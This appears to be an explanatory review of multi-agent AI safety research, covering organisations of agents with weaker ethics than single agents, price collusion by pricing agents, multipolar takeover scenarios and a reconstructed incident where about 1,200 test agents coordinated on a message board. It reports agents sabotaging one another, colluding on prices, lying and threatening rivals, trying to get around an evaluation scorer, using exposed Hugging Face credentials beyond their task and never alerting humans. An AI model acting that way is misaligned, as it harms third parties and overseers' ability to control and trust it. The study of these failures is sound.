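The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from organisations 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The researchers told the human raters to judge what would happen if a company followed the plan, so careful wording shouldn't have helped either side. But only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how much raters would have disagreed. The raters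 were also members of the public rather than ethicists.

### Why the organisations did worse

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and identified two main causes. First, when a manager divides a task, constraints that it doesn't include in the subtasks tend to get lost. Second, in the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents responsible for web searches or financial projections only did their assigned work. Single agents, which have to consider the whole problem, always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

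One run of the news task shows how this happens in a program. The single agent ranked articles by

$$\text{engagement} \times (1 - 0.7 \times \text{misinformation risk})$$

Under this formula, a false article with an engagement score of 0.9 and a risk of 1 gets 0.27, while an accurate one with an engagement score of 0.5 and no risk gets 0.5. The accurate article ranks higher even though fewer people would read it.

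In the team, one agent wrote a document saying that the program should minimise misinformation. Another wrote the ranking code, which used

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

This puts the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the team's 50 recommended articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The team's selection had 4.1 million views and the single agent's had 2.7 million. The task set a limit of 5%, which the single agent copied into its documentation, but the team wrote 20% in its documentation.

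The team's formula would have made sense for choosing which articles a moderator should check first, so the coder may have misunderstood its job. Shen and colleagues accept that a lack of skill can cause an alignment failure. The result is the same for readers of the news service, but the remedy may be different, because a clearer job description could fix a misunderstanding but might not change an agent that knowingly puts views first.

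The other cause is that agents who notice a problem often fail to change the result. Some consultancy agents emailed colleagues about ethical concerns, but the colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. Other agents went along with bad proposals, adding caveats. In another run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy anyway.

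Whether adding agents makes a group safer depends on whose objections can stop the work. Suppose each of five agents has an independent 30% chance of objecting to a harmful plan. If any objection stops the work, the group stops 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agent. If only the agent writing the final proposal can stop it, and that agent ignores the others, the group still stops only 30% of the time. In the consultancy, an objection was just another email and could not stop the work.

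Both explanations are based on transcripts, and they fit the examples well. To confirm them, researchers would have to change one cause at a time, for instance by copying the ethical constraint into every part of a task and measuring how much of the gap remains. The organisations also differed from the single agents in several ways at once, with more agents, narrower roles and many rounds of messages.

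The researchers varied the form of the consultancy, sampling 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat, some with one central agent and some with random connections. These differences had little effect. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. Every organisation that no other beat on both the ethics and business scores consisted entirely of agents with those instructions or entirely of agents without them. Adding even a few such agents to a well-behaved group lowered its ethics score without a matching gain for the business. These results don't rule out a structural remedy, because the researchers tested common designs and not ones built to protect a constraint.

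In separate tests, every agent was told to ignore ethics. This instruction made single agents refuse the consultancy tasks more often, while organisations of agents went further with the unethical plans. Someone with bad intentions can also divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless, so that agents that would refuse the whole task agree to do their part.

### Results that limit the finding

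The gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table shows the average score of organisations minus that of single agents, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
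| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and the sepsis task, the ethics gap and the business advantage both almost disappeared, which suggests that much of the earlier organisations' advantage came from acting unethically. General caution alone doesn't explain the change, because single agents scored about the same with either model.

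On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap between them did not change. But a team running on Opus 4.5 still scored about 0.07 higher than a single agent running on Opus 4.1. A company choosing what to deploy may care more about this result than about the gap, since a better model can make a team safer in absolute terms even when the team is less safe than a single agent running on the same model.

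Averages can also hide rare failures. On two consultancy tasks, about a car factory and an election, organisations of Opus 4.5 agents sometimes produced proposals with very low ethics scores. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in organisations, so its results are weak evidence of what happens to aligned members. GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send their emails or format them correctly, so single agents got better business results. Because OpenAI doesn't train its models on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's specification. They found differences on only some tasks, including a gap of 1.4 points on the loan task.

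The grading instructions create part of the conflict between profit and ethics. Business graders had to mark down proposals that switched to an easier or more ethical problem, and reward cutting costs and raising revenue as much as possible. A single agent that redirected the bank towards fair loans was therefore bound to lose business points, so the business results are weak evidence that organisations are better at consulting. The ethics results don't depend on those instructions, and human ratings support the results. But detailed plans may give any rater more to object to, and the organisation's loan proposal was much more specific than the single agent's.

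The software scores avoid this problem because they come from running the programs. The ethics gaps there were also much smaller, at around 0.15.

The researchers designed all twelve tasks to put money and ethics in conflict. That is a sensible way to look for a weakness, but it doesn't show how often organisations behave worse in ordinary work. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that groups might be more aligned than single agents in other settings. For example, a second agent could catch a privacy leak that the first had missed, but none of these tasks was designed to measure that kind of benefit.

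### Changing the members' values

If a group inherits its members' values, changing those values should change the group predictably. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day to survive and starts with about eight. Every day it can work in one of three factories, explore, send messages, give resources away or attack another agent. A successful attack removes the victim from the community and transfers its resources to the attacker.

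The factories together can produce at most 25 units a day, and only at an efficiency they never quite reach. Production alone therefore can't support all 25 agents.

The researchers instructed agents to emphasise or suppress one of ten values from a standard psychological list at a time. When they suppressed benevolence in every agent, the population quickly collapsed, and when they emphasised it, the community was stable. Emphasising power kept the population low. These results give the composition claim some support, since agents with kinder instructions formed a community that survived better.

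Other values had less obvious effects. Emphasising tradition increased cooperation and made resources more equal, but it slightly reduced the population, and suppressing tradition made the community more robust. Benevolence was associated with more flattery. A developer who chooses values because they sound desirable in one agent could therefore misjudge their effect on the group.

The effects also depended on what share of the agents had the instructions, and sometimes changed abruptly as that share grew. The sharp change came at about a quarter of the agents for suppressed benevolence and about three quarters for emphasised power. A community can therefore depend on nearly all its members having a value, which is a problem for any argument that assumes it is enough for almost every agent to be aligned.

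Zhang and colleagues measured how far the community was from collapse by the distance between two estimated population levels. The population tends to collapse if it is below the lower level and to recover towards the higher level if it is above the lower one. With no value instructions, the distance was 19 agents. Suppressing benevolence reduced it to 5.4. Suppressing power reduced it to 11.2, even though emphasising power was harmful, so weakening a value doesn't always have the opposite effect on the group's safety from strengthening it.

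The study has clear limits. Instructing an agent isn't equivalent to training it, because instructions shift its behaviour temporarily and may affect several values at once. The study used GPT-4o, an old model, and relied on another model, GPT-5, to identify behaviours such as flattery and deception in the logs. Resources were also deliberately scarce. Benevolence unsurprisingly matters where agents can kill each other for food, and the thresholds wouldn't apply in an office.

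### Does alignment fail to compose?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses several of these results to argue that "alignment does not compose". He reasons that if developers rely on a model's alignment to justify deploying it, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If the group needs a separate test, the guarantee for the individual model hasn't carried over. The same problem arises when the group deals with people, companies and governments, so developers have to establish alignment again at each level.

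He cites Shen and colleagues, the study in which conformity kept groups at opinions their members didn't favour, and other experiments. In one, agents with a shared objective began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted changed the group's decision. But he acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently, and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

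An experiment can refute the composition claim only if the members have the property and the group lacks it. Single Opus 4.1 agents averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics on the consultancy task, so they already had some flaws. The organisations may have magnified those flaws or created new ones. If they magnified existing flaws, better members should produce better groups, as happened with Opus 4.5 on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. If the organisations' structure created new flaws, better members won't be enough, which looks closer to what happened on the news task.

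Großmann's conclusion doesn't depend on those experiments, however. The two agents ordering painkillers can be perfectly aligned and still harm the patient, because each lacks a fact that the other has. One could reply that a perfectly aligned agent would suspect that others might be ordering the same drug, and would check. But then being aligned includes knowing how the rest of the group works. This makes the composition claim more plausible but removes its appeal, which was that a developer could establish that an agent is aligned by testing it alone.

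The evidence supports only the claim that alignment isn't guaranteed to carry over from individual agents to a group, so "does not compose" is misleading if it suggests that groups of aligned agents usually go wrong. Großmann also warns against treating every harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, and recommends judging a system against a target set in advance. This advice applies to groups as well. For example, a hospital can set a daily limit for each drug and test its two agents together, with the chart they will use in practice. It would have to repeat the test if it added a third agent that orders medicines without reading the chart.

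## Agents that serve different owners

A shared drug chart can keep two hospital agents safe because one hospital owns the agents and the chart. When agents have different owners, there may be no one who controls all the agents and what they share. Even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants, the combined result can be bad for the owners or for other people.

### Three ways faithful agents can fail

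Ana and Ben want to have lunch together, and each leaves the booking to their own agent. Ana's agent knows that Ben likes Thai food and books a Thai restaurant. Ben's agent books Ana's favourite pizzeria. Either place would have suited both of them, but they go to different ones. Agents can fail to coordinate like this even when their owners want the same thing. In this case, a single message between the agents would have prevented the failure.

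Conflict arises when owners want incompatible things and their agents do damage fighting over them. Communication between the agents may not help, because they can understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

Agents collude when they coordinate against the interests of those they serve or of third parties, for example when sellers' agents keep prices high at the buyers' expense. Owners may welcome this, so an overseer who checks only whether each agent serves its owner will find nothing wrong.

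### Three agents and one program

Anthropic deliberately set up a conflict in the experiment where three agents had to translate the same program into different languages. The agents were copies of one model. Each had its own machine and could also change a fourth machine, where the program ran. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

When the agents found that something was undoing their work, they quickly assumed that others were doing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own code. This happened with every model.

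The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to stop. The rest were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still going after four hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 understates the conflict between agents because it counts only how the episodes ended. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

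A truce can also leave owners without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a way to measure speed that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded and abandoned their instructions, although none of their owners had agreed to a contest. In other episodes, the agents removed their malicious code, explained what had happened and asked a human to decide. This is much better for the owners, who can then settle the matter among themselves.

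Two features of the experiment probably made the fighting worse. The agents had enough power over the shared machine to lock each other out, which a careful company would not allow. They also started out unaware of each other, so some of the hostility came from a misunderstanding. Rerunning the episodes with agents that know about the conflicting orders from the start would show how much of it did. But Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the situation isn't far-fetched.

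### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents compete to sell a product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. The game was a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices and buyers choose the cheapest seller if the products are identical.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

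The researchers then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed all offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how far the price stays above the competitive level, which is what matters to buyers.

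*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes overt collusion, in which sellers state their intent and agree to cooperate, from tacit collusion, in which they show a plan to coordinate without discussing it.

### Why a high price can last without an agreement

Tacit collusion is possible because sellers compete repeatedly. Eight shops buy a lamp for €10 and sell it for €15. Together they sell 80 a day, for a joint profit of €400, or €50 each. One shop could charge a cent less and sell all 80, making nearly €400 that day. But the others would notice and cut their prices the next day. If the price then fell to €10 and stayed there, no shop would make a profit on the lamp again.

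The shop has to choose between about €400 once and €50 every day. The answer depends on how much it cares about later profits. Let *δ* be the value today of €1 of profit tomorrow, so that €1 the day after tomorrow is worth *δ*<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If *n* sellers share a joint profit of *π* each day, keeping the price high is worth at least as much as undercutting when

$$\frac{\pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)}\;\ge\;\pi$$

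The profit cancels out, which leaves

$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

This derivation comes from *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission. The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the whole market. At a *δ* of 0.9, staying at €15 is worth €500 to each lamp shop, so none undercuts. At 0.8, it is worth only €250, and the high price collapses.

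Software that changes prices often can meet the condition easily. If sellers discount the future only because money could earn 10% interest a year, the condition holds for at most 11 sellers when they set prices once a year, but for more than 3,800 when they set them daily. No real market would behave quite like that, but the comparison suggests that adding a few sellers won't prevent collusion between agents that change prices often.

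The condition shows only that a high price can last, not that sellers will reach one. Charging €10 every day is just as stable, since a shop that raised its price alone would sell nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory can't predict which outcome an industry will reach. Collusion is also harder when new sellers can enter the market easily, because the threat of a price war deters less if a newcomer is going to wipe out the profits anyway.

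### What language models do in these markets

In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the main experiment and repeats it with a cheaper model. In the original, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but could not send messages. The researchers tried two instructions, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One added a warning against anything that would undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor could increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the warning about profitability raised them much further,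 in some cases above what a monopolist would charge.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had before. This is good evidence that such notes influence prices rather than just accompany high ones. Researchers can't return a human seller to an earlier decision and change what they were thinking, so in this respect collusion may be easier to investigate between agents than between people.

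Garra's version used DeepSeek-V3.1 and produced weaker collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the warning about profitability, compared with 29% of runs with the instruction that mentioned undercutting. Few runs came close to the monopoly price. The effect of the wording seems fairly robust, but its size depends on the model.

Mixing different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested markets with different models and found that the tendency to collude varied between them. Some agents led on price and others followed, without anyone telling them who should lead. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that when models differed in size, the larger one held the price up and the smaller one followed, so the difference could even strengthen collusion.

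### Rules for sellers

Garra tested three ways to lower prices. The weakest was a warning in the agents' instructions, which lowered prices but didn't eliminate overcharging. Expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect. These results are preliminary because they come from one model and a small budget.

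An instruction worked much better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, moved their prices from 57% above the paper's benchmark to 29% below it. Agents on different models may respond very differently to such an instruction, which would explain the disagreement with Garra. The larger problem in practice is that sellers write the instructions, and a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to tell its agent to avoid them unless a regulator checks.

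Damages give the owner a reason to care, but they require a court or regulator to estimate what the competitive price would have been. How the penalty is calculated also matters. Garra cites earlier work by Harrington in which a fixed fine did not change the price a cartel eventually settled on, while damages that accumulated with the overcharge did.

Current law may not cover tacit collusion. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agents with a private channel made something that looks like such an agreement, but the agents that watched a public board may not have. Ivaldi and colleagues note that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. The owners' intentions are little help either, because each owner asked only for profit and may never learn how its agent made it.

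### Competition that nobody can afford to leave

Collusion harms people because the agents compete too little. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the opposite case and asks what might happen if powerful AI systems compete without restraint. He calls a world with several such systems, and none in charge, a multipolar outcome.

He first argues that if owners can copy machine workers cheaply, wages will fall towards the cost of running a copy, which may be too low for a person to live on. People who own capital could still become very rich, since they would receive nearly all income, up from roughly 30% now. But the number of digital workers could keep doubling within minutes until they had used up all the available hardware and each earned barely enough to keep running.

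Under that pressure, anything that doesn't add to output becomes a luxury. Bostrom imagines digital minds that can hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, write their messages and make their decisions. A mind that prefers to do these things itself is like a person who grows vegetables as a hobby. If resources keep flowing to more efficient minds, those that do this work themselves eventually lose out. In the worst case, the economy becomes highly advanced but no conscious beings remain to enjoy it.

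This could happen gradually. Suppose two companies start with equal wealth. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 9% because it keeps people in charge of important decisions. After a century, the slower company has 29% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries about 1%. But its own wealth grows more than 5,000-fold in the first century, so a company can fall far behind without being ruined. Bostrom accepts this point about human wealth, but only if property rights hold. If the larger company can take what the smaller one owns, a modest difference in growth could ruin the smaller one.

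### Whether it ends with one power in charge

A multipolar world might give way to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. Bostrom describes several ways in which competition could lead to one.

If research runs thousands of times faster than it does now, a lead of a few days could let one rival finish a decisive technology before anyone else. This would be less likely if rivals could copy each other's discoveries equally fast. An organisation might also pull ahead by growing without the usual limits, because digital workers that share a goal need less supervision than people do.

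The remaining possibility is a treaty. Rivals could gain a great deal by avoiding wars and arms races, but they have to overcome three kinds of cost:

- Monitoring is expensive, and digital weapons research may leave few physical traces. Even a reliable lie detector might fail if an official could order a violation and then erase the memory of having done so.
- Enforcement requires an agency strong enough to overrule any of the parties. Bostrom observes that this agency would in effect be a singleton.
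- Bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain. If two people can share a dollar and each insists on sixty cents, neither gets anything.

An AI agent might be able to prove that it had bound itself to refuse anything less than 99% of the gains from a deal, and the other side would then have to choose between 1% and nothing. The other side could protect itself by committing beforehand to reject unfair offers. But if both had already made incompatible commitments, they would reach no deal and might go to war. Bostrom hopes that a shared idea of fairness would give them obvious terms to agree on.

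He concludes only that having several powers would not guarantee a good outcome, not that a singleton is certain. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that multipolar worlds are likely to be safer than worlds with a single superintelligence, because humans are less likely to lose power in them. The two views are compatible, since multipolar worlds could be safer than the alternative and still be dangerous.

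### Harm whoever fills the roles

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that for some kinds of harm, it doesn't matter much who does what. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

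In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and any company that holds back loses business. Before long, mostly automated companies are trading with each other faster than people can follow. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show harm to consumers, which antitrust policy usually looks for. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

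He then retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, banks automating instead of being bypassed, or countries with strict rules relaxing them because the others are growing faster. The ending is the same each time, because competitive pressure rewards whoever takes the next step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments as tkgilbert, says the structure of the market explains more here than the choices of individual firms.

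An overseer who shuts down one company leaves a gap for a competitor to fill. Critch recommends making individual systems safer, reducing competitive pressure, and creating ways for rivals to cooperate. Some processes of this kind are beneficial, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at providing regulation.

The stories are meant to show that a bad outcome doesn't need a villain, though they are not evidence that any of this will happen. Readers of the post questioned whether the stories show this. They asked why an AI system aligned with its company's owners wouldn't tell the board what is going on. The systems in the story seemed to them misaligned in the ordinary way.

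Critch answered that the boards themselves would give up control. At first, the system checks its decisions with the board. This makes the company slow, so the board tells it to check less often. The system warns that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop alone without its company falling behind.

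### Could the owners make a deal?

On this account, the owners have failed to bargain, and the condition for collusion can be extended to show what a successful bargain would need. Let *a* be what a company earns each month if all keep their checks, *b* what it earns if none do, and *d* what it earns if it alone drops them. If the others notice after *k* months and respond by dropping theirs too, each company does at least as well by keeping its checks when

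$$\delta^k \ge \frac{d-a}{d-b}$$

For the lamp sellers, *d* is the whole profit, *a* is 1/*n* of that profit, *b* is zero and *k* is 1, which gives the earlier result. If a company instead earns 10 when every company runs checks, 8 when none does and 13 when it alone cheats, the right-hand side is 0.6. With *δ* at 0.95 a month, the agreement can last only if the others notice cheating within nine months.

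Patience can sustain an agreement to keep humans in charge, just as it can sustain a cartel. Cheating on a cartel is easier to detect, though, because everyone can see prices, whereas a company can quietly stop consulting its board. This makes Bostrom's monitoring costs the main obstacle, and outside inspection the most obvious remedy. The comparison also suggests a difficulty for regulators, since public prices help buyers compare offers but also help sellers detect undercutting.

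Readers who were more optimistic than Critch argued that aligned AI systems could negotiate such deals for their owners, and that protecting human interests would reduce output by only a tiny fraction in the long run. Critch agreed about the long run, but he thinks companies that ignore human interests could gain a decisive advantage early on, before anyone has made a deal. The disagreement is mainly about timing, and nobody has measured how much a company would lose by keeping its checks.

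Critch mentions antitrust law as one reason boards may fail to agree, because competitors who meet to restrict what they do come under legal suspicion. A government could avoid that problem by requiring the same checks of every company. But the problem returns between countries, as in Critch's story about relaxed rules.

### Why curing one failure can make another worse

In the migration experiment, the best agents understood that the others had their own goals and found terms that all could accept. In the pricing game, agents that did much the same thing overcharged their customers. Training agents to reach agreement should therefore reduce conflict, but may increase collusion. The two cases differ in whether the agreement harms someone who has no part in it.

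Anderson expects developers to face this trade-off repeatedly as they train agents to work in groups. Agents that learn to cooperate as subagents may defer too readily to other agents, even when those agents are doing something wrong. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution might make them more independent, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't claim credit.

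Training agents to stand up to other agents also has risks. Claude, which Anthropic had trained to resist hostile agents, lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8. It isn't clear how much each contributed, but the result suggests that agents can become more aggressive and more collusive at the same time. Anderson also worries that an agent that learns to keep its goal under pressure from other agents may become harder for its overseers to correct.

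Closing communication channels also has drawbacks. It would have stopped the overt agreement on minimum prices but not the price-matching, and the agents that flooded the shared job queue had no way to coordinate. Eric Drexler has proposed ways of organising AI systems to prevent collusion, but in an open market no single designer decides how the agents are organised. Anderson warns that using another model to penalise collusion may just teach agents to hide it if colluding still earns them a higher reward.

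A developer who tests agents only for collusion, or only for refusing to cooperate, could easily miss that fixing one failure has caused the other. Suppose the agents of two furniture shops consider sharing a van for deliveries on the same street, which would save fuel and harm nobody. If they also agree that each shop will sell only to customers on its own side of the street, their customers lose the benefit of competition. A useful test would offer agents both deals and fail them if they refuse to share the van or agree to divide the customers.

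## Groups that agents form on their own

In the cases so far, somebody put the agents into a group, or at least the same market. Agents can also form a group that nobody planned, even when their developer intends each of them to work alone. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an extreme example of how united a group might be. Its chapter on multipolar outcomes describes the "superorganism", a group of digital copies that share goals and accept losses for the group's sake, much as worker bees die defending a hive.

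### What would count as evidence of a superorganism

Teamwork alone is weak evidence that agents have formed a superorganism, because agents with separate goals also cooperate when each expects to gain. Agents running on the same model may act alike without helping each other. Members of a superorganism would help others by giving up something they could have kept, without expecting a return.

Suppose an agent can run a risky test that lowers its own chance of passing its task by *c* but raises the chance of each of *N* other agents by *b*. Let *w* be the weight it gives to another agent's success, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). It volunteers when

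$$wNb > c$$

If 300 other agents would each gain one percentage point, *Nb* is 3. An agent that would lose a 60% chance of passing by volunteering does so only if *w* is above 0.2. An agent with no chance of passing has nothing to lose, so it volunteers at any *w* above zero. Sacrifices by agents that think they have already failed therefore reveal very little about *w*, and an observer should look at agents with a good chance of passing.

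An agent might also volunteer because another agent told it to. That would be obedience, which is possible without any shared goal.

### A message board for agents meant to work alone

The best-documented group of this kind formed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw and prove it by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the review for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI.

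Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent had to use couldn't give it the flag. The test's designers had not intended this. On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was one of these. It had noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

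Agents had done something similar before. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. In early July the agents' heavy use brought the service down, and OpenAI rebuilt it. This erased the messages, so the agents in the July test started again with an empty board.

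Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that an automated scorer would examine their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, but they spent days trying to get around it.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, then made itself a coordinator. It divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share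 falling from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

The agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file or project, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared store, but the team's file disappeared from the store and B didn't respond. Agent D had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked for a precedent, found that another agent had waited and then acted, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D.

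The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored a HOLD or overwrote another agent's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages digitally, which let readers check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one recipient trusted a signature without checking it.

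### How the group turned to Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for records that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to get data that the company had not made public. Another agent confirmed the method and posted it to the board, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in.

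About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
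|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that it was exceeding the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

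At least one agent worked out that another was probably uploading malicious datasets, judged this to be malicious and decided to avoid it. A different agent refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

The group also sometimes restrained its members. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, or manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to have been the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

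No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. One dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead and treated it as a reasonable authority.

The attack faded on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

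### What the members gave up

The group did some things that a single agent almost certainly could not. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can never observe how the scorer handles that answer. With the board, an agent could arrange for the others to get information about the scorer after its own run had ended. After many failed attempts, one agent used files and suggestions from perhaps a dozen others to reveal the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

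Wijk and colleagues list other milestones that they think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. For example, the group built easier versions of many of the programs its members were supposed to attack. But it never found a general way past the scorer in the period studied. The investigators also couldn't determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them from their goals.

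Much of this progress depended on experiments that could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left. Many volunteers had also seen the flag for their own task, which the agents called being "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. In terms of the inequality above, such an agent believed *c* was close to zero.

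One poisoned agent promised to run an experiment that would wreck its task, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent seems to have gone ahead after reasoning that this was fair and that the others would benefit.

An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early because doing so would forfeit its chance of passing, but it gave in when others urged it to sacrifice itself. This case looks like a better test than it is, because the agent was also poisoned and reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

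The agent that had first thought of sending back information after submission prepared a more ambitious version of the experiment but removed it minutes before submitting. It had decided that what the others would learn didn't justify the risk to its own task, and by then it also thought they had most of the evidence they needed.

These cases suggest that *w* was above zero, because agents with nothing to gain still made an effort to help others. The investigators also saw many agents share discoveries freely, and noticed none that just lived off the others' work. The board was as generous as a superorganism, but there is no clear case of an agent giving up good prospects, so its members' willingness to accept real losses is unproven. They also shared only some of their goals. Each wanted to pass its own task, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all.

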